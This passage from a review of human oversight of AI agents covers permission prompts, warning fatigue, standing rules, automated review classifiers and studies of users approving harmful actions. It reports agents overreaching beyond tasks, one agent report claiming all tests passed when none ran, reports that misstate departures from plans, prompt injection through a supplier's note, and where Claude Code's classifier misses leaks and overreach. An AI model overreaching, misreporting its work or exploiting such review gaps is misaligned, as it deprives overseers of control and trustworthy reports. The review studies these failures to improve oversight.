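The second row shows the case where the assistant drops only harmless prompts and keeps the dangerous one. Ruth should then read every prompt carefully, even though she is no more diligent than before. A designer who tells her to concentrate because she skips 40 prompts a day is blaming her diligence for a problem caused by the harmless prompts.

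But Ruth doesn't know the numbers in the table. She can learn how often prompts are false alarms only by reading some of them, and she may never find out about a harmful one that she approved. If the assistant forwards a private letter to a stranger, her screen may show nothing unusual. Her decision to stop reading could be wrong even if it is reasonable given what she has experienced.

Herley's estimates are also based on financial losses, which can be averaged across people and often recovered, whereas the disclosure of a medical letter can't be undone with a refund. Herley puts direct US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, and notes that banks generally refunded the victims.

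Warnings can also deter attacks, a benefit that doesn't show up in a count of the people they rescued. Herley found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anybody and considers such warnings almost entirely false alarms, but the same paper observes that attackers avoid faulty certificates because they don't want to trigger the warning. Similarly, if most people read their assistants' prompts, attackers would have less reason to try tricks that trigger one.

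Even so, Herley takes into account the demands on users' attention, which designers tend to leave out. He compares people who give security advice to villagers who overgraze a common pasture, because each adviser uses people's attention as if it were unlimited. An assistant that connects a dozen tools could have the same problem if every toolmaker added one more confirmation.

### Warnings that people heed

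Some warnings remain useful even when repeated. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used anonymized reports from Firefox and Chrome to measure how people responded to about 25.4 million real warnings in May and June 2013. The table shows how often they continued to the site anyway.

| Warning about | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
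| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of these six warnings, most people who saw the warning heeded it. People heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always correct, more often than the certificate warnings, which were often triggered by badly configured but harmless sites. We would expect this difference if people were making reasonable judgements, but the warnings also differed in design, which may explain part of it.

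People also showed signs of habituation to Chrome's certificate warnings. The most common error, an untrusted certificate, made up 56% of the warnings. People continued past it 82% of the time, and about half the clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18%. People continued past those 57% of the time, and half the clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt take this difference as a sign of warning fatigue, but the errors also differ in other ways. A site with an untrusted certificate triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, while an expired certificate may surprise them.

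Users continued past certificate warnings at very different rates in Firefox and Chrome, partly because Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again each time. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one faulty site and continues to another nine times. Her rate of continuing would be 50% in Firefox, if it remembered her decision and warned her about the second site only once, and 90% in Chrome. An "always allow" button would distort approval rates for AI agents in a similar way.

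Requiring more clicks did not obviously deter people. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to get past and Firefox's took one, but more people continued in Chrome. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, and that further clicks rarely change their minds. If so, a second "Are you sure?" would give Ruth another click without making her reconsider.

These warnings were also rare. Chrome installations that showed any malware warnings averaged fewer than three in about five weeks. The right response to a warning was nearly always to leave, whereas a permission prompt usually concerns something the user wants done, so she should usually allow it and has to pick out the exceptions. The browser counts show that a rare, accurate warning that blocks the page can stop most people, but they offer little evidence of how people would treat forty requests a day that are nearly all fine.

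### Choosing which requests to show

Research on phone permissions shows how much a system might have to reduce its prompts. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged 27 million permission requests by apps. Apps made sensitive requests, such as to read the phone's location or text messages, 213 times an hour per person, so a prompt for each would have appeared about every 17 seconds, day and night. Three-quarters of all requests occurred when the person had no visible sign that the app was running.

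After the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request. Participants said they would have blocked 149 of 423 such requests (35%), usually because the app didn't seem to need the data or because the data were private. They objected to 43% of requests from apps that weren't visible at the time, compared with 29% from visible apps.

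Phones usually ask the first time an app wants a kind of data and then apply the answer to later requests. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, studied how well this works with 131 people over an average of 32 days. Participants' phones occasionally asked whether they would have allowed something an app had just done, and they said they would have refused 60% of these requests. Asking on first use matched their answers 84% of the time. A model trained on each person's earlier answers and the circumstances of each request, such as which app was on the screen, matched about 95% of the time and would have prompted people only when its confidence was low.

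Even with an error rate of 5%, the model would make about ten decisions an hour that the owner would have made differently, if that rate held for all 213 sensitive requests an hour. Asking on first use would lead to about 34 such decisions.

The answers were also hypothetical. The phone didn't block anything, so participants lost no features by refusing, and they might have refused fewer than 60% of requests if their answers had taken effect. The researchers collected answers for weeks, but they calculated the model's accuracy from the records, so nobody experienced the effects of its decisions. Egelman and colleagues tested blocking warnings in sessions of about forty minutes, and the browser reports covered weeks of warnings but didn't track how individuals' behaviour changed. Of these remedies, only changing a warning's appearance has been tested by observing the same people's behaviour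 for weeks.

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, concluded from five days of scans that single sessions are a valid substitute for longer studies of habituation. That conclusion applies to the pattern of attention, but not to whether people would keep reading a smaller number of well-chosen prompts, because they would also be learning how often the system chose correctly. If the model stopped asking Ruth about messages to her landlord, she would have more attention for the other prompts, but she would no longer learn from prompts what the assistant was telling him.

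## Experiments on permission settings for AI agents

Standing rules could spare Ruth many prompts without a model having to predict her wishes. She could decide once that her assistant may never delete anything. The software would then enforce that rule as strictly on the fortieth attempt of the day as on the first, even while she slept, and a persuasive message from the assistant couldn't change it. A rule about a consequence, such as deleting or spending, would also cover tools she has never heard of. But this would work only if Ruth could decide in advance and the software could recognize which actions her rule covers.

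*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the first requirement with people and the second with a language model.

### Three ways to supervise the same day

In the August 2026 experiment, 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions. The day consisted of sorting email and calendar entries in the morning, getting to the airport in the afternoon, and finishing travel plans in the evening. The day's task required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants saw a plain description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

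Each participant worked under one of three designs:

- Approval of every action (34 people): the participant allowed or denied all 18.
- Automated review (44 people): a model had judged the actions beforehand. It let 8 through and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreach actions.
- Standing rules (35 people): before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fitted none of these categories and ran automatically.

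| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the rules group than in the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than in the automated-review group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead under every design, so the other groups didn't block more overreach simply by refusing everything. The rules saved about seven prompts per person compared with approving every action, but the reduction in total time was too small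 to distinguish from chance.

People in all three groups said they felt in control, and their ratings didn't differ reliably. People in the rules group apparently didn't notice that they had the weakest protection.

In the automated-review group, the model removed eight of the 18 prompts, all for required actions. People in this group still blocked no more overreach than those who answered every prompt. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for 18 prompts to tire anyone.

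### Why the rules stopped so little

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules (81%) to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the agent attempts the action. In the rules group, 148 overreach actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The rules group also approved a larger share of the overreach they were asked about (67%) than the group asked to approve every action (40%) or the group under automated review (46%). Selection could explain some of this difference, because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, leaving more permissive people to answer. But selection can't explain much of it. Across the whole rules group, including the ten people whose "never" rule protected their private information, the assistant still read private messages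 for 19 of 35 people (54%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) in the group asked to approve every action.

Perhaps participants felt that choosing "ask" was already a precaution, so they relaxed when the agent asked for permission. This is a guess, because Yan did not collect their reasons.

Before the simulated day, all participants said what an assistant should do in eight example cases, two for each category. In the rules group, 56 of the later overreach prompts matched an example for which the same person had answered "never". Participants approved 24 of the 56, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one. This partly supports setting rules in advance, since people were stricter when they considered the question beforehand, although they hadn't turned their stricter answers into rules.

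They often had good reason not to. The next table shows what each category contained and which rules people chose for it. In the first three rows, the split between "allow" and "never" is derived from the paper's totals.

| Category | Required actions | Overreach actions | "Allow" | "Ask" | "Never" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spend money | 1 | 2 | 1 | 31 | 3 |
| Send or publish information | 3 | 2 | 2 | 31 | 2 |
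| Delete something | 2 | 1 | 5 | 29 | 1 |
| Access private information | 0 | 2 | 2 | 23 | 10 |

Someone who chose "never" for sending would have stopped the assistant from answering a dinner invitation and telling a roommate about the trip. Choosing "never" for private information would have caused no such problem that day, but participants could not have known this when they wrote the rules. Preferences about data also depend heavily on the situation. *PrivacySIM* summarizes a study of 203 people in which the same person would share location data with one app but not another.

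Mixed categories are only part of the explanation. In 22 cases, a participant had answered both examples in a category with "allow" or both with "never", but chose the matching rule in only 11 of them. People were apparently reluctant to commit to a rule even when their earlier answers agreed.

### What else could explain the result

The three designs differed in several ways, including when people decided, how broad the decisions were and which actions ran without a prompt. The experiment therefore compares whole designs and can't isolate the effect of having people write their own rules.

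Recruitment may also have weakened the study. The software first assigned people to the three designs at random, but too few ended up in the rules group, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone, and they could have differed from the others. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action and 19 points less than the automated-review group. Adding the later participants narrowed these gaps, though the original rules group had only 16 people.

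The word "overreach" may also make some approvals sound worse than they were, because it covers anything outside the assigned task, including things a traveller might be glad of. Participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight 88% of the time when asked to approve each action, 84% under automated review and 100% under standing rules. Excluding that call, the three designs blocked about 68%, 60% and 45% of the remaining overreach, so the gap between them is as large as before. But the experiment still counts it against a participant if she knowingly accepts $12 travel insurance, which isn't a failure of oversight.

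Nobody's own money or messages were at stake either. This probably made people in every group more willing to approve things, so the percentages are a poor guide to what Ruth would do with her own bank records. The comparison between groups is less affected, because none of them had anything real at stake.

A single short day also puts standing rules at a disadvantage. Ruth would write her rules once and benefit from them for months, while her attention to prompts would probably decline. If prompts become much less effective after the first week, even a few firm rules could protect her better than careful approval did in this experiment. Testing this would require people to use their own rules for several weeks.

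### Deciding which tools a rule covers

In the experiment with people, Yan had checked by hand which category each action belonged to, so the software always applied the rules correctly. A real assistant would have to determine the categories for every tool it encountered. Yan built a program that sits between the assistant and its tools, has a language model label each tool when it first appears, and stores the labels. The model receives only the tool's name, description and inputs.

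To test the labels, three people classified 120 tools from Model Context Protocol servers. A tool could have several labels, such as "create", "delete", "send" and "spend". The test compared labels from the language model and three simpler methods with the human consensus.

| Method | Exactly the same labels | Main action correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model reading the tool's description | 72.5% | 90.0% |
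| Searching for keywords | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Copying the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| OAuth-style scopes | 16.7% | 75.8% |

The language model's figure is slightly inflated because it includes 20 tools that Yan had used to refine the model's instructions. The model's labels exactly matched the human labels on 69.0% of the other 100 tools.

The OAuth-style method classed each tool as "read", "write" or "admin" and assigned it every action in that scope. The assigned actions usually included the tool's main action, but the full set of labels was seldom right. Such a scope is a valid but loose upper bound on the tool's powers, so a rule about "write" can't allow sending while forbidding deleting. These three levels are coarser than Gmail's fourteen scopes, so the 16.7% is evidence against broad labels, not against OAuth scopes in general.

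The language model still wasn't accurate enough to enforce a prohibition. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of the tools they should have left alone.

One reason is that a label can be mostly right but leave out the action that matters. Suppose a tool both updates and deletes calendar entries, and the model labels it only "modify". The label covers the tool's main action, but Ruth's rule against deleting won't block the tool. The model also labels a tool once, for everything it can do, regardless of what a particular request would do. This works badly for a general tool that can run any command.

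Sending doubtful cases to the user helped only a little, reducing the 14% to 11% while raising the share of needless interruptions from 4% to 7%. Most of the mistakes were made with high confidence, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence level that triggered a question. The labels could also change by chance. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs. Because the program stores the first answer, a single wrong label could apply every time Ruth's assistant used that tool.

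An error rate of 14% per tool becomes serious when an assistant has many tools. If five of Ruth's tools could delete things and the errors were independent, there would be about a 53% chance that her "never delete" rule would miss at least one. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the rate for ordinary tools may be lower. But the rate could be higher for tools from a malicious toolmaker, who could write misleading descriptions, because all the descriptions tested were ordinary ones.

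### Real agents with simulated users

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built working agent software and tested it on simulated users, whereas Yan used real people and a scripted agent. The software lets researchers swap one permission design for another. *Janus* compared six "permission assistants", which involve the user in different ways, across three scenarios and three kinds of simulated user.

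User input was critical and could greatly improve privacy and security. Brigham and colleagues illustrate why with a message that asks an email agent to forward the details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the mailbox's owner knows whether the sender is a relative, and the agent cannot make up for lacking that knowledge by being careful.

AI help could reduce the mental effort of deciding what to permit, but no design was best in every situation. One permission assistant turned a user's single decision into a broader rule. Yan reports that simulations of users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. A person who lets the agent forward the reunion details to her cousin hasn't necessarily decided that it may forward her other family messages.

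Simulated users let researchers compare many designs cheaply and under identical conditions, but they get tired only in the way their makers specify. *Janus* can therefore show how much worse a design performs if people stop paying attention, but not how soon real people will stop. The value of user input also depends on how good the answers are. Yan's participants had a plain description of every action and still approved at least 40% of the overreach they were asked about, so a design that does well with an attentive simulated user could do much worse with Ruth.

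### Whether people notice an agent's errors

An "ask" rule helps only if the person answering can tell when something is wrong. The unwanted actions in Yan's experiment were easy to spot because the description named them. In practice, an agent's mistake may have happened several steps earlier or involve a detail that no prompt mentions.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people oversee Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. The agent displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a technology company used it for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated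 a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three arrived at the correct answer. In another task, a participant read in the list of actions that a shopping cart held three items and believed it, but the cart held two.

The second study tried shorter displays with 12 people. They recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the percentages are only suggestive. The participants' explanations are more informative. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, a mistake that a flowchart of sensible steps would encourage.

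For the third study, the researchers improved the checklist and linked it to the full record. Twelve new participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new checklist and 73% with the ordinary display, a difference that could easily be chance. They found errors faster with the checklist, but were more confident when they missed one (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). Green check marks may have contributed to this confidence, since the checklist ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record showed it as complete, even if the record was wrong.

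Programmers have an advantage over Ruth because they can inspect and run what an agent produces. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes inserted a defect. The defective code passed an automatic check, but the instructions had said the check covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. More skilled programmers did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

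A visible failure seemed to make people careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task that had failed the check, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second sequence, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Many agents also write a report when they finish, so the overseer does not have to read a list of actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares such reports with the records of 5,115 coding sessions. Half of the sessions had 59 or more actions, but a typical report made four claims, and reports mentioned about 9% of the agent's actions on average. A short report has to omit most steps. More worryingly, when an agent had departed from its plan, the order of events in its report tended to resemble the plan more than the record. One report stated that all tests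 had passed, although the agent had run none. The study did not test readers, so it shows what overseers would miss if they relied on the reports, but not what they would conclude from them.

Watching an agent live is also difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Participants often protected themselves by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, which is reasonable for someone who can't follow the details but leaves the task unfinished.

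### What an approval screen can add

People did better when the prompt put the relevant facts in one place. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless on their own. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

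The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
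| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed one sentence explaining that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor, without indicating whether this broke the user's instructions. Its advantage over the log was uncertain, at 7.9 points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Most of the improvement came earlier, as the screens gained information. Some of that may be because the first two screens did not show the user's restriction, which is easier to enforce when people can see it.

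This suggests that a standing rule could also serve as a reminder in the prompt, even when it leaves the decision to Ruth. If she had written "never tell my landlord about my finances", a prompt about a message to him could show those words above the message text. Hossain and colleagues showed volunteers invented instructions, so nobody has tested whether people respond the same way to instructions they wrote themselves.

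At 33 seconds each, 40 prompts a day would take Ruth about 135 hours a year, compared with 24 hours at the six seconds assumed earlier. She would also see far fewer unsafe requests than the volunteers, who had good reason to stay alert because half of their prompts were unsafe. Such a screen makes sense for a few serious actions. It also depends on software that reconstructs what happened earlier, and the researchers' own monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test.

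### Rules that settle something

The best support for deciding early comes from *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites with 48 participants. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they did much less to help people intervene once a problematic action was visible. If people are poor at catching mistakes as they happen, preventing them beforehand matters more.

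Unlike Yan's rules, a plan covers a single task. Ruth can tell more easily whether she wants each step of tomorrow's trip than whether she will ever want an assistant to spend money. But agents depart from plans. It can help if the user confirms some of the steps along the way. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), users in earlier research preferred this to confirming only at the end, because one early error can force the agent to start again.

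One can work out from Yan's list of actions what stricter rules would have blocked. Setting private information to "never" would have blocked two of the seven overreach actions and none of the 11 required actions. Setting all four categories to "never" would have blocked all seven overreach actions, but also six of the required ones, including the ride to the airport. No combination of "allow" and "never" for these categories could have allowed the ride and blocked the lounge pass, because both cost money and they differ only in whether the participant had asked for them.

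The rule "Never buy anything I haven't asked for" would put the boundary in the right place, but something would still have to judge what the user had asked for. The model in the automated-review group made roughly that judgement. If the software had blocked all ten actions that the model referred to participants, it would have stopped all seven overreach actions and three required ones: booking the ride, throwing away a promotional email and deleting a duplicate itinerary. When participants decided about the same ten actions, they blocked 54% of the overreach, and 97% of all required actions went ahead. Asking participants therefore allowed the ride to the airport to be booked, but it also let through nearly half of the actions they hadn't asked for. The experiment covered one model on one scripted day, and Yan cites a test in which automated review in a commercial product missed some actions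 it should have caught.

Ruth could reserve "never" for things she can't imagine wanting, such as permanently deleting a calendar, and add narrower rules with experience. Yan proposes that if a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the software could suggest an "allow" rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. This would spare Ruth many prompts about messages to her landlord, but it would also recreate the problem that simulated users exposed in *Janus*, because ten approved notes about repairs are weak evidence that she would approve an eleventh that mentions her bank balance.

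## Observations of consent screens and AI agents in use

Yan's participants had nothing of their own at stake when they supervised a scripted assistant. Records of real websites and agents avoid this weakness, but they mostly show what companies requested and what people clicked, and don't show what anyone understood.

### What websites request

When people sign in to a website through Google or Facebook, the site needs only enough information to recognize them next time, which makes excessive requests easier to identify. In *Empirical Analysis and Privacy Implications in OAuth-based Single Sign-On Systems*, Morkonda, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2021) recorded what popular sites in five countries requested through Google, Facebook, Apple and LinkedIn in the summer of 2020. Of 184 US sites, 146 offered at least two of these options, and 43 of the 146 requested different kinds of data depending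 on which one the visitor chose. Airbnb, for example, asked Facebook for a visitor's home town, location, birthday, friends and liked pages, but asked Google and Apple only for basic details such as a name and email address. On 42 of the 43 sites, at least one option released only basic details, so those sites could evidently sign people in without requesting more.

Visitors could hardly have known this, because comparing three options could mean logging in to three providers. The consent screens also didn't show how long access would last.

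Morkonda and colleagues found that sites tended to list the most private sign-in option last, and suggested that this might be a dark pattern, a design that steers people against their own interests. Their list of sites supports the first point, since the last option released only basic details on 36 of the 43 sites, compared with 11 for the first option. The list is weaker evidence of a dark pattern, because the last option was Apple on 27 of those 36 sites. Apple had introduced its sign-in service only the year before, and the service never releases more than a name and an email address. Sites that added the new button below the old ones would have produced much of this pattern without intending to.

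For *Everybody's Looking for SSOmething*, Dimova, Van Goethem and Joosen sent an automated browser to 100,000 popular sites in October 2021. They found OAuth sign-in on 6,211 of them, and 1,151 of these (18.5%) requested more access than the provider's minimum. Many of these larger requests were made through Twitter, which offered sites only three levels of access. Three-quarters of the sites that used Twitter chose one of the two levels that let them post as the user. Of the 3,000 sites with several sign-in options, 706 requested more access through one provider than through another.

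The researchers then tested whether sites needed the extra data. They took 100 sites that requested more than the minimum, cut each request down to the minimum, and tried to sign in:

- On 65 sites, nothing changed.
- On 24 sites, the site asked for the missing information after sign-in. Eight of these asked for it even when the researchers had granted full access, so they apparently never used what they had requested.
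- On 11 sites, sign-in failed or produced an error message.

Dimova and colleagues looked only at the first page after sign-in, so some of the 65 sites may have needed the data later. Their test is still better evidence than a count of requests, because they removed the access and watched what happened. Users could seldom remove access themselves, since only 5 of the 33 providers in use let them refuse individual items. Facebook was one of the five, but it put the choices behind an extra click and ticked every box in advance.

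Excessive scopes would be harder to identify for AI agents. A site that only signs people in needs a known minimum set of scopes, whereas Ruth's assistant must read her mail to answer it, and whether it also needs to delete mail depends on what she wants it to do. Researchers could count the scopes that agents request, but they would need to know the user's purposes to judge whether any were excessive.

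### What an approval rate can show

Most published data on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which records the use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97% and concludes that many users probably approve by reflex.

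Users may well approve requests without checking them, but a high approval rate is poor evidence that they do. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, which is more than Claude Code's users approve. The table shows how four reviewers would handle 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful.

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Harmful requests approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
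| Refuses exactly the ten harmful requests | 99.9% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 10 |
| Refuses the ten harmful requests and 690 harmless ones | 93% | 0 |
| Refuses 700 harmless requests and no harmful ones | 93% | 10 |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, though one is perfectly safe and the other is useless. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless requests that she refuses. Her approval rate is 1 − *hc* − (1 − *h*)*f*. If *h* is 0.001, refusing every harmful request instead of none lowers the rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The rate therefore depends almost entirely on how often she refuses harmless requests, and she may refuse those because she has thought of a better way to do the job.

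The approval rate also leaves out prompts that users have set the agent to skip. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. It reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so the second kind of rule gives the agent nearly as much authority as the first, even though it sounds narrower. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips prompts altogether.

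Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is Anthropic's better evidence for reflexive approval, since people who never read anything wouldn't reject plans so much more often. But rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for changes, so the difference doesn't show that users would object to many more commands if they read them.

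### How many harmful requests people approve

To measure how many harmful requests reviewers approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command would not run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Automated review, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed. If these rates held for the ten harmful requests in the table, people would approve about nine of them and automated review would approve about one.

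The testers didn't know what the study was measuring, which makes the result more believable than one from people who had been told to look for danger. But they were working in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a programmer working with her own files. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless prompts, which would help show how well they distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. The figure also varies between studies. Yan's participants, who read plain descriptions of a short list of actions, blocked about 60% of the overreach when asked to approve each action individually.

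Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce such a fall, but part of it may arise because people who approve quickly get through more prompts and so could be overrepresented among those who reached 50.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison comes from real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

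### How automated review works

In Claude Code, tools that only read or search run without review, and so do edits to files inside the project. Most other actions, including shell commands and messages to outside services, go to a reviewing model called the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the results of earlier actions, such as the text of web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions.

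The classifier first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the same information again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for both steps:

| Test | Error | First step alone | Both steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Overreach allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
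| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Leak allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step removes most of the needless blocks but lets through more of the harm. The 17% is the most relevant figure for oversight because it comes from actions an agent actually attempted. It is also the least certain, since with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

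*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also reports an outside test by Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded under auto mode. This is reassuring about the product but is little evidence of how well the reviewer works, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks unaided. Even with all prompts and review switched off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

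### Limits that nobody stated

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested automated review in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each agent worked through 128 maintenance tasks, and an answer key listed what it was allowed to change. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the automated reviewer approved.

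The reviewers approved 54% of the overreaching actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked some legitimate actions. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of the overreaching actions and 37% of the legitimate ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's 89%, because Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, while Yang and colleagues used ordinary commands aimed at the wrong things. For 132 of the 143 overreaching actions, neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule the action broke.

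The researchers then resubmitted the actions to the reviewers, with and without a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and for which project.

| Product | Overreach approved, original request | Overreach approved, limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | Legitimate actions blocked, limits stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
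| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Codex and Qwen Code did no better with a stronger reviewing model and the original request. Claude Code seemed to improve, with misses falling from 10 of 24 to 1. But the stronger model had declined to answer any of the 197 requests for a second look, and Claude Code treats no answer as a block. Stating the limits also changed what the agents attempted, and none of the 384 runs contained any overreach when all the tasks were repeated with the limits included.

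The benchmark was deliberately ambiguous, so the high miss rates aren't estimates for everyday use. The improvement is a best case because the researchers took the limits from the answer key, whereas a real user would have to think of them. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to clear out old rehearsal invitations, and it is about to delete some that other singers put in the choir's calendar. A reviewing model can't determine that she meant only her own, but Ruth could stop the deletion if the prompt showed whose invitations they were.

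A reviewer can understand the user's request and still miss what the action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which Claude Code's automated review allowed exactly the command the user had asked for. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. Each command had more authority than its name suggested. The paper's own system blocked both commands because it gives the approving model a report of a command's effects, such as the changed file or the shrunken database. The agent then found a safe way to finish each task. A person approving commands by name would probably have made the same mistake as Claude Code's reviewer.

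### Interrupting instead of approving

People can also let an agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users of Claude Code move towards this style. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

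Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in the method of oversight, not a loss of it. In its view, an overseer must be able to step in when it matters but doesn't have to approve every action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead emphasizes that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

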